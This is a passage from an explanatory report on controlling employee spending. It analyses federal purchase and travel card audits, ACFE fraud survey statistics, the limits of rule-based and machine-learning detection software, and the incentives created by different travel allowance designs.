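A similar disagreement arose at the Department of Transportation in 2026. Its inspector general projected that control failures had affected $123 million of card purchases, while the department put the figure at $281,000, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOT Has a $123 Million Purchase-Card Problem. DOT Disputes the Math* (2026). Both agreed that the controls needed fixing. The amount spent on purchases with a failed control is usually much larger than the amount wasted or stolen, so readers need to know which one a headline figure measures.

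### What do the latest risk ratings show?

Many recent reports are risk assessments, in which an inspector general decides whether a card programme needs an audit. SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration Charge Card Program Risk* (2026) rated the risk low at an agency that spent about $21 million on purchasing cards in fiscal year 2025. DOL OIG's *U.S. Department of Labor's Purchase and Travel Card Risks* (2026) rated the department's risk very low. AbilityOne Commission OIG's *Final Evaluation Memo* rated the risk low for fiscal year 2025 at a small agency that supports jobs for blind and disabled people, and concluded that no audit was needed.

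The State Department OIG gave a low risk rating to the card programme at a commission that manages the border with Mexico, then left the programme out of its audit plan for fiscal year 2026. It based the rating on the programme's size, controls, training and past audits, and on what its own investigators had seen. A low rating therefore does not mean that auditors tested a random sample of purchases and found few problems. Past audits also affect the rating, and a low rating is a reason not to audit, so an agency could keep its good record partly because nobody has audited it recently.

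Ratings from different inspectors general are also hard to compare. According to FEDweek, the State Department's controls were generally adequate in fiscal year 2018, but its inspector general rated the risk high because the programme was large, at about $109.5 million. Veterans Affairs had a programme about 42 times as large that year, at $4.6 billion, and its inspector general had found repeated breaches of the rules, but FEDweek gives its risk rating as moderate.

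The Social Security Administration reported no misuse of its cards in fiscal year 2025, but it failed to submit its violation reports for that year until March 2026, during the inspector general's assessment. The agency blamed the delay on a reorganisation of the card programme after a presidential order that also froze most card spending for 30 days. The report of no misuse may well be accurate, but the agency's system for reporting violations had stopped working for a time.

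Inspectors general also have fewer people to check such reports. The Partnership for Public Service found that the average Cabinet department's inspector general office had shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, according to Newhouse (2026) in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*.

### Does low reported misuse mean low misuse?

The Defense Department's reports to OMB show that an agency's reports can leave out misuse that has already been found. The 2012 Act exempted the department, but it chose to report violations to OMB. DoD OIG's *DoD Reporting of Charge Card Misuse to OMB* (2018) compared those reports with the figures that the armed services had supplied. For the second half of fiscal year 2015, the services had reported 1,043 cases of purchasing card misuse to the department's purchasing policy office, which passed on only 47 to OMB.

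The office sent OMB six of the 755 cases the Navy had reported and none of the 247 the Air Force had reported. It sent all 41 of the other cases. Six months earlier, the office had reported 722 cases for the Navy and 421 for the Air Force, so anyone who compared the two reports would have seen that something was wrong.

The auditors blamed poor procedures. The office emailed the services a spreadsheet with no instructions or definitions, then copied their totals into its report. Some officials counted only card misuse by employees as fraud, while others counted only theft of card numbers by outsiders. The department corrected its past reports in 2017. That year OMB stopped requiring quarterly figures on misuse, and the department decided to keep its data for internal use.

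Travel card reports were even less complete. Over two years, the department told OMB about 139 administrative or disciplinary actions, when it should have reported at least 263,160, including those for late payment.

Even accurate reporting covers only the misuse that someone has found. The department reported 2,665 cases of purchasing card misuse for fiscal years 2015 and 2016. Adding the missing 996 brings the total to 3,661, or about 1,800 a year. Its staff made 5.2 million micro-purchases in fiscal year 2014, and if GAO's government-wide estimate of 2% applied to them, about 104,000 were improper. At 0.5%, roughly the lowest rate consistent with GAO's sample, the number would have been 26,000.

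The comparison is rough because GAO counted purchases with no documents as improper and based its estimate on only five cases. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the violation reports left out most improper purchases, although many of those would have been minor.

A high number of reported cases can be a sign that an agency is good at finding misuse. The Navy reported far more misuse than the other services and was the only one that kept records of the individual purchases behind its totals. The auditors considered its controls over finding and reporting misuse sufficient. The Air Force and Army may have had less misuse or just found less of it.

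An organisation can learn more by checking a random sample of purchases itself, including ones nobody has reported. The inspector general recommended something similar in 2018. The department already had officials review purchases that its software flagged as suspicious, and the auditors wanted it to recheck a random sample of those reviews each month to see whether the officials' conclusions were right. The department responded by describing how well the software's rules worked, so the auditors left the recommendation unresolved.

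## How much do employers lose to misuse of spending authority?

Nobody knows how much employers lose in total when staff misuse their authority to spend. Fraud investigators have collected data on losses in individual cases, but private firms publish almost nothing about the share of their spending that employees misuse.

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE, 2026), is the largest collection of cases. It covers 2,402 cases, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, of people defrauding their own employers in 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and the middle half of losses ran from $22,000 to $600,000. A few very large frauds pulled the average up to $1,457,000, even after ACFE capped the largest losses.

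### False expense claims and billing schemes

With an expense claim, the employee pays first and asks the employer for the money back. Suppose a salesperson takes a $40 taxi to meet a customer. She could claim $60 for the ride or claim the $40 twice. She could also claim for a taxi to her sister's birthday party, or for a ride that never took place. ACFE counts all four as expense reimbursement fraud.

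In a billing scheme, an employee gets the employer to pay a bill that is false, inflated or for a personal purchase. The invoices described earlier, from a fake company in a cousin's name, are an example.

| | False expense claims | Billing schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 13% | 21% |
| Median loss | About $36,000 | $90,000 |
| Middle half of losses | $10,000–$100,000 | $20,000–$371,000 |
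| Median time to detection | 18 months | 14 months |
| Loss per month | $1,900 | $6,400 |

The monthly figures match the median loss divided by the median duration, so they are only a rough estimate of how fast employers lose money.

False expense claims cost less than billing schemes but last longer, probably because each claim is small. An employee could take $1,900 a month by claiming eight invented dinners at about $240 each, and a manager who knows the employee often entertains customers may see nothing odd in any of them.

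### Where does personal spending on a company card belong?

ACFE classifies personal purchases with the employer's money as billing schemes. P&N's *Detecting Purchasing Card Fraud*, a guide from an accounting firm, puts purchasing-card fraud in the same category. If the office manager buys a $180 barbecue for her garden on the workshop's card, the purchase counts as a billing scheme. If she pays with her own card and claims the money back as workshop equipment, it counts as a false expense claim, although the workshop loses the same amount.

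ACFE publishes no separate figure for company cards, and the $90,000 median for billing schemes is probably too high for them. An employee who invents a supplier can bill $90,000 in one invoice, but a cardholder with a $4,000 monthly limit would need almost two years to steal that much. Higher limits allow larger thefts, such as the $642,000 the Forest Service lost through convenience cheques.

Cardholders can disguise personal purchases with poor paperwork. Internal Auditor's *On the Frontlines P Card Fraud Detection* advises reviewers to look for illegible or homemade-looking receipts, late expense reports, and the same vague purpose, such as "Office Supplies", on every purchase. Honest employees also lose receipts and file late, so these signs justify questions but don't prove theft. Someone committing fraud may instead forge neat paperwork. In ACFE's survey, the culprits created false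 paper documents in 39% of cases and altered genuine ones in 33%.

### Which frauds get into the survey?

ACFE asked each examiner to describe only the largest fraud they had investigated in the period, which makes the typical loss look larger than it is. If an examiner handled 19 frauds of $2,000 each and one of $100,000, the typical fraud cost $2,000, but only the $100,000 one enters the survey. This matters a good deal because 29% of the examiners had investigated more than 20 cases in the previous two years.

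False expense claims may be more common than their 13% share suggests, because a small fraud is less likely to be the largest an examiner has investigated. The survey also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, those that a manager handled without calling an examiner, and investigations that were still open or had not identified a culprit with reasonable certainty. ACFE received 10,276 responses but could use only 2,402.

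The survey describes serious frauds that someone has found and investigated, but it cannot measure how often employees commit fraud because it does not count employees who had the same opportunity and stayed honest.

### How did the frauds come to light?

Most often, somebody told the employer.

| How the employer first learned of the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
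| Management review | 13% |
| Examination of documents | 5% |
| Reconciliation of accounts | 5% |
| Accident | 4% |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% |
| External audit | 2% |
| Surveillance | 2% |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% |
| Confession | 1% |
| Other | 5% |

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. They may know things that receipts don't show. A colleague might recognise the barbecue in the office manager's garden, or a supplier might complain that a rival wins every order.

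Colleagues may also notice changes in how somebody lives. According to the examiners, 39% of culprits lived beyond their means and 29% had financial difficulties, signs an AI agent would never show. But ACFE has no matching figures for honest employees, many of whom also have money problems, so an employer cannot use these percentages to judge how suspicious these signs are.

Employers try to encourage tips with hotlines and training. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 85% had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones. Hotlines can include web forms, and people who used a formal reporting channel were twice as likely to choose a web form as a telephone line.

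ACFE overstates the benefit of training. It says trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of those who did had received fraud training and 29% had not. But 67% of the organisations in the survey trained their employees, so about two-thirds of tips would have come from trained employees even if the training had no effect. After adjusting for this, a fraud at an organisation with training was only about 1.2 times as likely to be exposed by an employee's tip as a fraud at an organisation without it.

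The 3% figure for automated monitoring may understate how useful the software is. Only 49% of the organisations monitored their data proactively, and software that stops a theft after one purchase leaves no large case for an examiner to report. Measuring the software's actual performance requires a different kind of test.

### Who causes the largest losses?

Losses rise steeply with the culprit's seniority and with the number of people involved.

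| Culprit | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |
| One person acting alone | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two people | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more people | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |

Frauds by owners and executives lasted about three times as long as those by ordinary employees, and employers lost money to them about three times as fast. Subordinates may hesitate to question senior people, who can approve larger payments. Senior people can also tell somebody to ignore a rule, as the former head of contracting at Fort Stewart reportedly did when a coordinator found the split purchases.

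Frauds by groups, by contrast, lasted no longer than frauds by one person, so groups took more only because they took money faster. Much of that extra speed may reflect the number of thieves. Two people who take $125,000 have taken $62,500 each, not much more than the $55,000 that one person takes alone. Larger groups took more per person ($108,000) if they had only three members, but ACFE does not say how many they usually had.

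Segregation of duties forces a dishonest employee to find a partner, and in 49% of the surveyed fraud cases the culprit had at least one. That figure is not the control's failure rate, because the survey excludes employees who gave up on fraud when they could not find a partner.

The partner in the fraud may work for the supplier. When the culprit worked in purchasing, 83% of cases involved corruption, such as bribery or a conflict of interest, compared with 45% of all cases. The buyer who split the inflated price of the work gloves with the supplier would count as corrupt. Purchasing staff caused a median loss of $120,000.

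Employers would have struggled to screen these people out when hiring. They had run background checks on 64% of the culprits, and 88% of those checks found nothing of concern.

### Do controls reduce losses?

ACFE asked which of 18 anti-fraud controls each organisation had when the fraud took place, then compared the median losses with and without each one. The median loss was lower with each control, by an average of 37%.

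| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% |
| Hotline | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
| External audit of financial statements | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
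| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 7% |

On its web page for the survey, ACFE accurately describes controls as "associated with" lower losses, but in one place in the report it says that having a control "reduced fraud losses". Comparing organisations with and without a control cannot establish that the control reduced losses, because the two groups may differ in other ways that affect their losses.

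A code of conduct, for example, only tells employees how to behave, so it is unlikely to halve the cost of fraud by itself. But 88% of the organisations had one, and the few that did not were probably careless about other things too. An organisation that reviews its accounts is also likely to have a hotline, an audit department and a training programme. The 18 comparisons may therefore all measure much the same difference between well-run and badly run organisations.

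Organisation size probably explains little of the gap. Small firms had far fewer controls. Only 17% of those with under 100 employees monitored their data, against 58% of larger ones. Yet the small firms' median loss of $126,000 was close to the $123,000 at organisations with 10,000 or more employees. Who committed the fraud could matter more, since an owner who steals from the business can also decide not to have the accounts reviewed.

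A control can also lower the median loss by uncovering small frauds. Suppose three firms monitor their data and three don't. In each group, one firm loses $20,000 to fraud, one $40,000 and one $150,000. The firms with monitoring discover all three frauds, so their median loss is $40,000. The firms without it discover only the $150,000 fraud, so their median is $150,000. Monitoring appears to have cut losses by 73%, although both groups lost $210,000.

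Controls that prevent fraud altogether create the opposite problem. If surprise audits deter nine out of ten employees who would otherwise steal, and the tenth steals $150,000, the survey records only the $150,000. The comparison also excludes organisations with no fraud, however good their controls are.

Hindsight may add another bias, because the examiners described the controls after they knew how much the employer had lost. After a large theft, an examiner may decide that managers had not really reviewed anything.

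Some of the association could still be causal. Organisations that held surprise audits took a median of 8 months to discover frauds, compared with 16 months for those that did not, and stopping a theft earlier should limit the loss. In the survey as a whole, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds that ended within six months and $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. But these figures don't show how much a firm would save by introducing surprise audits. A large employer could find out by holding them at a randomly chosen half of its offices, then checking all offices equally thoroughly and comparing the losses found in each half.

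### Is 5% of revenue a measurement?

ACFE's best-known figure is its estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. The estimate comes from asking fraud examiners, not from the 2,402 cases. The cases could not produce such a figure because they exclude organisations that had no fraud and, for most of the others, include only the largest fraud. Examiners may overestimate how common fraud is because they spend their careers looking at it, but they may also know about losses that employers never report.

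A firm with revenue of $50 million a year would lose $2.5 million if it lost 5% of that. To lose that much, it would have to suffer 24 frauds of the survey's median size, or fewer than two of the average size. Nobody can say which is more realistic without knowing how many frauds a firm suffers.

ACFE also applies the 5% to the world's economic output in 2024, $110.98 trillion, to get more than $5.5 trillion lost to fraud globally. This adds another error, because the 5% is an opinion about the share of revenue lost, and revenue is not the same as output. If a mill sells $60 of cloth to a glove maker, who sells the gloves for $100, the two firms have revenue of $160 but have produced only $100 of final output.

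### What do surveys of private card programmes find?

People who run card programmes seem much less alarmed. IOFM's *Five Practices to Prevent P-Card Misuse and Fraud* (2019), from a membership organisation for finance staff, calls the programmes "highly reliable". In its survey, 27.7% of respondents had ever witnessed misuse and 16.9% had ever been victims of fraud. These percentages don't measure the size of losses, so a programme with one lunch wrongly charged to a card counts the same as one with a $100,000 theft.

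Programmes with more cardholders have more incidents. According to IOFM's *P-Card Misuse* (2019), 53% of respondents with between 501 and 1,000 cardholders acknowledged an incident, as did 60% of those with more than 1,000. This pattern can arise even if cardholders in larger programmes are just as honest. If one cardholder in 1,000 misuses a card and gets caught, a programme with 750 cardholders has a 53% chance of at least one incident, while a programme with 50 has a 5% chance.

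A more useful measure, which Gupta and Palmer used in 2003, is the value of misuse as a share of card spending. According to a summary on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, misuse was "not a significant problem", and the share was lower at state and federal agencies than in the sample as a whole. The summary gives no percentages. If private firms had more misuse than government, audits of federal cards would understate the problem elsewhere.

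Surveys like these can count only the misuse that administrators know about, and administrators have some reason to make their own programmes look good. In Gupta and Palmer's later survey, 20% of card users accounted for 80% of the spending, according to PYMNTS, so a low overall rate could also hide serious misuse in many small programmes.

An audit of card records can find problems that administrators miss, but it often counts rule violations as well as theft. At Delaware State University, auditors found that 487 of 6,116 card transactions, or 8%, appeared to break the rules, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *Lax purchasing card controls cost this employer $208,540*. These transactions included 120 gift cards worth $4,180, which are risky because the holder can spend them on almost anything. The article treats the whole $208,540 as a cost, but a purchase can break the rules without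 causing a loss. GAO, for example, found little sign of fraud in federal micro-purchases despite the missing paperwork.

These low figures are compatible with the large losses ACFE reports. Suppose 100 firms each spend $10 million a year on purchasing cards, and one cardholder steals $36,000 over 18 months. An examiner would report a $36,000 fraud. But the 100 firms together spent $1.5 billion by card in that time, so they lost only $24 of every $1 million. Even if nine more frauds of the same size went unnoticed, the loss would be $240 per $1 million, or 0.024%.

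An employer who confused these figures could make a bad decision about cards. The average federal purchase in 1997 was $446. A 5% loss on that amount would be $22.30, more than the $15 the Air Force expected to save by using a card. A 0.024% loss would be 11 cents.

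## How well does software find misuse in card records?

Continuous auditing uses software to check every transaction soon after it reaches the accounts, whereas a traditional audit examines a sample, perhaps once a year. The software tests each purchase against rules or a statistical model and sends suspicious ones to a person. Internal auditors still rely mainly on samples and can miss important transactions, according to *Applied Machine Learning to Anomaly Detection in Enterprise Purchase Processes* (2024). A software search for repeated payments to one person would have covered every cheque the Forest Service employee wrote to her boyfriend.

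Continuous auditing is still a detective control, but it can end a fraud sooner. A cardholder who steals $4,000 a month costs the organisation $48,000 if an annual audit catches her after a year, and $4,000 if software catches her after the first month.

### What can the tests detect?

Rule tests look for signs that investigators already associate with misuse. Baker (2010), in *Forensic Audit and Automated Oversight*, lists several signs that the Defense Department used, including round amounts just under a limit, a seller with the same name as the cardholder, and a seller that fewer than five cardholders use. The earlier search for split purchases is also a rule test. Rules are easy to explain to investigators, but they find only the kinds of misuse that somebody thought of.

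Software can also compare a purchase with the cardholder's history. If the office manager usually buys tools near the workshop on weekdays, a $450 charge in another city on a Sunday stands out. *A data mining approach using transaction patterns for card fraud detection* (2013) applied this idea to the amounts in public purchasing card data to detect use by someone other than the cardholder. The method is less suited to catching dishonest cardholders, because steady misuse becomes part of their normal pattern. The postmaster's history, for example, would have made each new dating subscription look normal.

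Duplicate tests check for two payments for the same thing. Suppose an office manager pays $180 for a drill by card, but the shop also sends an invoice and accounts payable pays it. Neither payment looks wrong by itself, so the software must compare the card records with the invoices. Oversight Systems, which sells monitoring software, advertises this check. The check can raise a false alarm if the office bought two identical drills.

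Digit-frequency tests look at a whole set of purchases. Under Benford's law, the first digit *d* appears in many natural sets of numbers with frequency

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

so about 30% of amounts start with 1 and 9.7% with 4. If 200 of an office's 1,000 purchases start with 4, when the law predicts 97, cardholders may be splitting purchases to stay under a $500 limit. They may also just be buying a lot of fuel at $40 to $49 a tank. The law works best when amounts vary widely and have no artificial ceiling, but a $500 limit is exactly such a ceiling and distorts the digits even if nobody splits anything. Christodoulides (2026), in *The Payment Heterogeneity Index*, cites the method's restrictive assumptions as a reason to look for alternatives.

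### Why can an accurate test give mostly false alarms?

Suppose software flags 95% of improper purchases and passes 95% of proper ones. GAO's 2017 audit estimated that 2% of small federal purchases were improper. At that rate, 100,000 purchases would include 2,000 improper ones, and the software would flag 1,900 of them. It would also flag 5% of the 98,000 proper purchases, or 4,900. Only 28% of the 6,800 flagged purchases would be improper.

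The rarer the misuse, the larger the share of false alarms.

| Improper purchases, out of 100,000 | Improper purchases flagged | Proper purchases flagged | False alarms, as a share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (2%) | 1,900 | 4,900 | 72% |
| 500 (0.5%) | 475 | 4,975 | 91% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 95 | 4,995 | 98% |

The software is still useful, because a random sample of 6,800 purchases would include only about 136 improper ones. But somebody has to read all 6,800 files, and a reviewer who has just cleared 50 proper purchases may not look very hard at the next one.

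Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching the last few improper purchases. If the software in the first row caught all 2,000 improper purchases, the share of flags that were correct would rise only from 28% to 29%. If it instead flagged 1% of proper purchases, down from 5%, the share would rise to 66%.

### The Defense Department's 2002 review

The Defense Department searched a year of its purchasing card records for possible fraud. According to DoD OIG, the department's purchasing card office asked for the work in October 2001, a few months after a congressional hearing on card misuse. Baker writes that 35 auditors, investigators and GSA officials listed 115 possible signs of fraud, and that programmers could turn 40 of them into computer tests. About 300 auditors and investigators worked on the project.

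| Stage | Purchases | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All purchases | 12 million | – |
| At least one warning sign | 6.5 million | 54% |
| A chosen combination of signs | 13,393 | 0.2% |
| Examined by auditors | 8,243 | 62% |
| Questioned for some level of misuse | 1,250 | 15% |

The review led to 175 cases with adverse action and 100 new investigations. The 12 million purchases were worth $6.5 billion.

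More than half of purchases had at least one sign of possible misuse, so a single sign was almost useless for deciding which purchases to examine. Some combinations of signs were much more informative.

| Combination of signs | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Entertainment website, at a weekend or on a holiday | 97% |
| Purchases from one seller, by a cardholder who was also the approving official | 67% |
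| Internet purchase billed through a third party | 57% |
| Suspicious kind of seller, with many transactions | 53% |
| Round amounts near the limit, at one seller that few cardholders used | 43% |

Baker calls these the top-performing combinations but does not say how many purchases each rate is based on. The number matters because the best results in a large set of tests are partly luck. If auditors examined 20 purchases for each of 40 combinations, and no combination was really better than the 15% average, the best would probably still score 30% or more. Luck is very unlikely to explain a rate of 97% unless that rate is based on only a few purchases, but the lower rates might fall if the department repeated the tests the following year.

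Combinations work because an honest purchase often has one suspicious feature but seldom several. Suppose that each of three signs appears in half of improper purchases and a tenth of proper ones, and that having one sign doesn't make another more likely. In 100,000 purchases, of which 2,000 are improper, the results would be:

| Signs required | Purchases flagged | Improper, as a share of flags | Improper purchases missed |
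|---|---|---|---|
| One particular sign | 10,800 | 9% | 1,000 |
| Two particular signs | 1,480 | 34% | 1,500 |
| All three | 348 | 72% | 1,750 |

Requiring all three signs makes reviewers far more productive, but it misses seven out of eight improper purchases. The gain is smaller if the signs tend to occur together in honest purchases. For example, an honest purchase close to the card's limit is more likely to look like part of a split purchase, so the second sign adds little to the first.

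The 2002 results do not show how much misuse the department missed. Auditors questioned roughly one in every 10,000 purchases, concentrating on those with the chosen combinations. To estimate the misuse among the other 12 million, they would also have needed to examine a random sample of those purchases.

### The Army's 2012 test

The audit that described Fort Stewart's gifts was mainly a test of monitoring software. The Defense Department had developed a Purchase Card On-Line System to look for suspicious patterns, and its purchasing card office ran it on 96,508 Army purchases from June to November 2009. The system flagged 69,014 of them, or 72%, as high-risk, so a reviewer would learn very little from the flag.

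The office's deputy director then picked the 3,451 purchases most likely to be improper, and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General examined a random sample of 112. It found that 17, or 15%, broke the rules. Eleven were the split purchases and payments described earlier, and four had no paperwork. The other two were executive chairs for a general's conference room, bought with money meant to improve soldiers' lives, and 42 knives to give away as safety awards.

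The auditors considered the software useful, but their test could not show how well it worked. They did not check any purchases that the software passed, and the sample was too small to give a reliable rate even for the 3,451. GAO's later estimate of 2% suggests the selection was better than picking purchases at random, although GAO applied different tests.

The result is clearer evidence against the Army's existing reviews. Approving officials and coordinators had found only one of the 17 violations, at Fort Stewart, and no one had acted on it. The Army relied on manual checks, and only two people in its central office monitored a programme with about 4.5 million purchases a year.

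Those two people could not have used the software's full list either, because at the same rate it would have flagged 3.2 million purchases a year. Even the deputy director's narrower selection would have come to about 161,000, or more than 300 per working day for each of them. Somebody would have had to divide the cases among local officials or write stricter rules.

Army officials had said the system was too difficult to introduce because it did not fit the Army's command and accounting structure. After the audit they agreed to try it, but they declined to review the other 3,339 purchases and proposed new guidance and further audits instead. If 15% of those purchases also broke the rules, the Army left about 500 violations unexamined.

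### How does the Army review purchases now?

The Army has since replaced the data-mining part of that system with Insights on Demand, a commercial product from Oversight Systems. *3-5. MasterCard Insights on Demand (IOD)*, a section of the Army's card procedures, calls it an artificial intelligence platform, but much of the process depends on written rules and human reviewers.

*11-4. Data Mining Case Review and Closure* describes the software's two tiers of rules. Tier 1 rules apply in the same form to every Defense Department purchasing card. Tier 2 rules are also mandatory, but the Army can tailor them to local needs. For instance, a base that runs a weekend training school might not need to investigate every Saturday purchase.

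When a purchase breaks a rule, the software opens a case and sends it to the cardholder's billing official, the Army's term for an approving official. The official checks the cardholder's file and answers a set of questions. The case then goes to a programme coordinator, who checks the file again, records any violation and closes the case. Coordinators can also open cases, and must open one for any violation they find in another review.

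The billing official has 15 days from the end of the billing period to finish reviewing a case, and the coordinator has 30. A coordinator may suspend the account if the first deadline passes, and a more senior coordinator must suspend it if the case is still open at 30 days. One weakness is that the billing official may have approved the purchase under review, so the coordinator's check is more independent.

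Tailoring lets the software close some Tier 2 cases automatically, which saves work but could hide misuse. To guard against this, the software reopens a random 1% of those cases and assigns them to reviewers. Suppose it closes 10,000 cases and reopens 100. If reviewers find misuse in three of the 100, the Army can estimate that about 300 of the 10,000 involved misuse and infer that its tailored rules are too lenient. If they find none, the true number could still be close to 300, because a sample of 100 is too small to rule out a rate of almost 3%.

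The random check covers only purchases that broke a Tier 2 rule. It cannot reveal a fraud that breaks no rule at all.

### Did officials use the travel card software?

The Defense Department also has travel card software, which Visa supplies through Citibank. In a January 2025 audit report, the DoD Inspector General concluded that officials were not using it effectively. The same audit identified the airman's casino withdrawals.

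In fiscal year 2023, officials opened 22,518 cases on cards billed to individual travellers, and judged 80% of them valid. Of the cases they completed, 15% involved misuse, abuse or potential fraud. The rate was the same in the 2002 review and the 2012 test, probably by coincidence, since reviewers chose the purchases in different ways. The misuse in the 2023 cases came to $274,262, or about $43 for every $1 million spent on the department's travel cards that year.

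Much of the spending never got this review. More than a third of the organisations required to monitor individually billed cards, and 93% of those responsible for centrally billed accounts, had no active user of the software. As a result, nobody used it to review 3.9 million transactions, worth $1.2 billion. One Air Force coordinator, responsible for 386,559 cardholders, did not know that the software existed. The Defense Travel Management Office, which runs the card programme, had known since 2018 that some organisations had no users.

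The rules were also out of date. After the 2015 casino audit, officials added to them the names of casinos and the companies that run their cash machines. The largest of these companies, Global Cash Access, later changed its name to Everi, and the casino rule no longer matched it. Over the 15 months covered by the next audit, the software failed to flag 1,666 Everi withdrawals, worth $237,950, as coming from a high-risk seller.

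Officials had not turned past cases into new rules. Between January 2020 and April 2024, reviewers found 149 improper purchases from Google, such as games and music subscriptions. No one added Google to the rules, and another 6,139 purchases, worth $149,692, went unidentified.

Other rules produced too many warnings. Several rules for cash machines overlapped, so the software gave its highest risk score to more than 215,000 withdrawals in a year, even though travellers are allowed to withdraw cash for expenses. The travel office responded by adding a $300 threshold. This should reduce false alarms, but a cardholder could avoid detection by keeping each withdrawal below $300, and one of the airman's casino withdrawals was for $267.49.

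Some of the auditors' own warning signs could also cause false alarms. The auditors counted 3,246 bar purchases on holidays and days with major sporting events as likely misuse, abuse or potential fraud. These purchases averaged $35 each, and some could have been travellers' dinners. The auditors did not report checking them individually.

Even active users left some cases open for months. Reviewers were supposed to finish within a month, but 986 cases from fiscal year 2023 were still open on 1 January 2024, after an average of 154 days. The travel office had set the software to alert senior officials only after 365 days, because it wanted fewer cases to reach them.

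The department agreed to update the rules and to require one more level of coordinators to use the software. It refused to include all coordinators at once, arguing that the workload would be unsustainable and would slow the system down. That concern is reasonable because so many of the cases turn out to be valid, but it also means the department needs better rules before it adds more reviewers.

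A second audit, in November 2025, covered the Citibank system that officials use to manage the accounts. The DoD Inspector General again found that officials did not use their policies and data systems effectively, and blamed inadequate guidance and training. Citibank had also failed to supply a working audit trail report, which its contract required. The press release says these failures put "$6.4 billion at risk", but according to GSA's *DoD Government Travel Charge Card Program*, that figure is the programme's entire spending in fiscal year 2023, not an estimate of misuse.

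The travel office has since given coordinators more specific instructions. At a February 2026 training session, *Executing a Successful Government Travel Charge Card Program* (Lynn and Harrison, 2026) told them to run several reports every month. They should compare open accounts with the staff list to find people who have left, and look for purchases by cardholders who were not travelling. The second check is promising because it combines card data with travel records, which can show that an ordinary-looking restaurant charge was made in a week when the cardholder was at home.

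Coordinators must now also read the monthly report of declined charges. Some declines are not misuse, such as when a delivery app attempts to bill a subscription to a closed card still saved in the app. A rule change in March 2026 requires senior programme managers to check that coordinators use the reports.

### Does machine learning do better?

Machine learning could find patterns that nobody has written a rule for. Recent research has mostly tested it on company accounts and payments to suppliers, so the results apply only indirectly to employees' cards. Researchers also rarely have records that show which payments were improper, so they often use unsupervised methods, which look for unusual records without needing examples of misuse. *Unsupervised Outlier Detection in Audit Analytics* (Li, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) studies such methods on US federal spending data.

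An unusual payment may be proper. Christodoulides used the pattern of payments to each supplier to pick out 0.6% of suppliers in British municipal data for closer attention. This narrows the search, but an auditor still has to find out whether anything is wrong with those suppliers. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, combined machine learning with auditors' existing rules to shorten the long lists that the rules produce. They used synthetic data, so the results may not carry over to a real company's accounts.

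A detector with a high hit rate can also have large gaps in what it finds. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, added five kinds of artificial anomaly to the real accounts of four companies and examined what an auditor would find in the first 100 entries on each detector's list. On the largest set of accounts, with about 280,000 entries, three detectors found an average of 98 anomalies in their first 100 entries. But at least 95.8 of these were of one kind, entries in an account the company had never used before.

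To measure this problem, the researchers divided the 100 reviews equally among the five kinds, giving each a share of 20, and gave no credit for finding more than 20 of any kind. Suppose a list contains 96 anomalies of one kind and one each of two others. With equal weights, its score is

(20/20 + 1/20 + 1/20 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.22

although 98 of its 100 entries are anomalies. A list with only 11 anomalies of each of three kinds scores 0.33. In the actual test, a detector that found about a third as many anomalies as the three leaders got a higher score than any of them, because it found more kinds.

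The same could happen with card purchases. Software that puts 98 casino withdrawals at the top of its list would seem excellent, even if reviewers never reached the split purchases and invented suppliers further down. But an employer that loses most of its money to one kind of fraud may reasonably want more of that kind on the list, rather than equal shares.

Retraining on reviewers' decisions did not solve the problem. In a separate test on synthetic accounts with eight kinds of anomaly, the researchers retrained a model after each round of reviews. The number of anomalies found per 100 reviews rose from 40.0 to 68.3, but the average number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. Reviewers had labelled only entries that the model already ranked highly, so it mostly learned to find more anomalies of the same kinds. An employer could reduce this bias by using some reviews to check randomly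 chosen purchases, including ones the software rates as normal.

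## How do employers control travel costs when the right amount is a judgment?

Software can flag an unusually expensive hotel bill, but a person still has to decide whether the hotel cost too much. If the maintenance workshop sends a technician on a three-day course, her card has to work at hotels and restaurants. Category codes cannot distinguish a $95 room from a $400 suite. The right amount depends on the city, the season and how late she booked.

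Employers have four main ways to set the amount, and they give the traveller different reasons to economise.

| Design | What the employer pays | What the traveller gains by spending $1 less |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed daily allowance (per diem) | A set amount per day, whatever the traveller spends | $1 |
| Actual cost up to a cap | What the traveller spent, up to the cap | Nothing below the cap, $1 above it |
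| "Reasonable" cost | What the traveller spent, unless a reviewer objects | Nothing, except a smaller risk of an objection |
| Approval before booking | The price a manager approved | Nothing, once the manager has approved |

Of the four methods, only approval before booking lets a manager compare prices while the cheaper room is still available. GSA enforces it by keeping employees' travel card limits at $1 until someone approves their trip, according to *Fiscal Year 2024 Risk Assessment of GSA's Travel Card Program*, a report by the agency's inspector general. This works for flights and hotels, but approving each dinner in advance would be too tedious.

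### A $90 allowance and a $90 cap

Suppose the workshop will pay up to $90 a day for the technician's meals, and she would spend $50 a day if the money were her own. With a fixed allowance, she receives $270 for three days, spends $150 and keeps $120.

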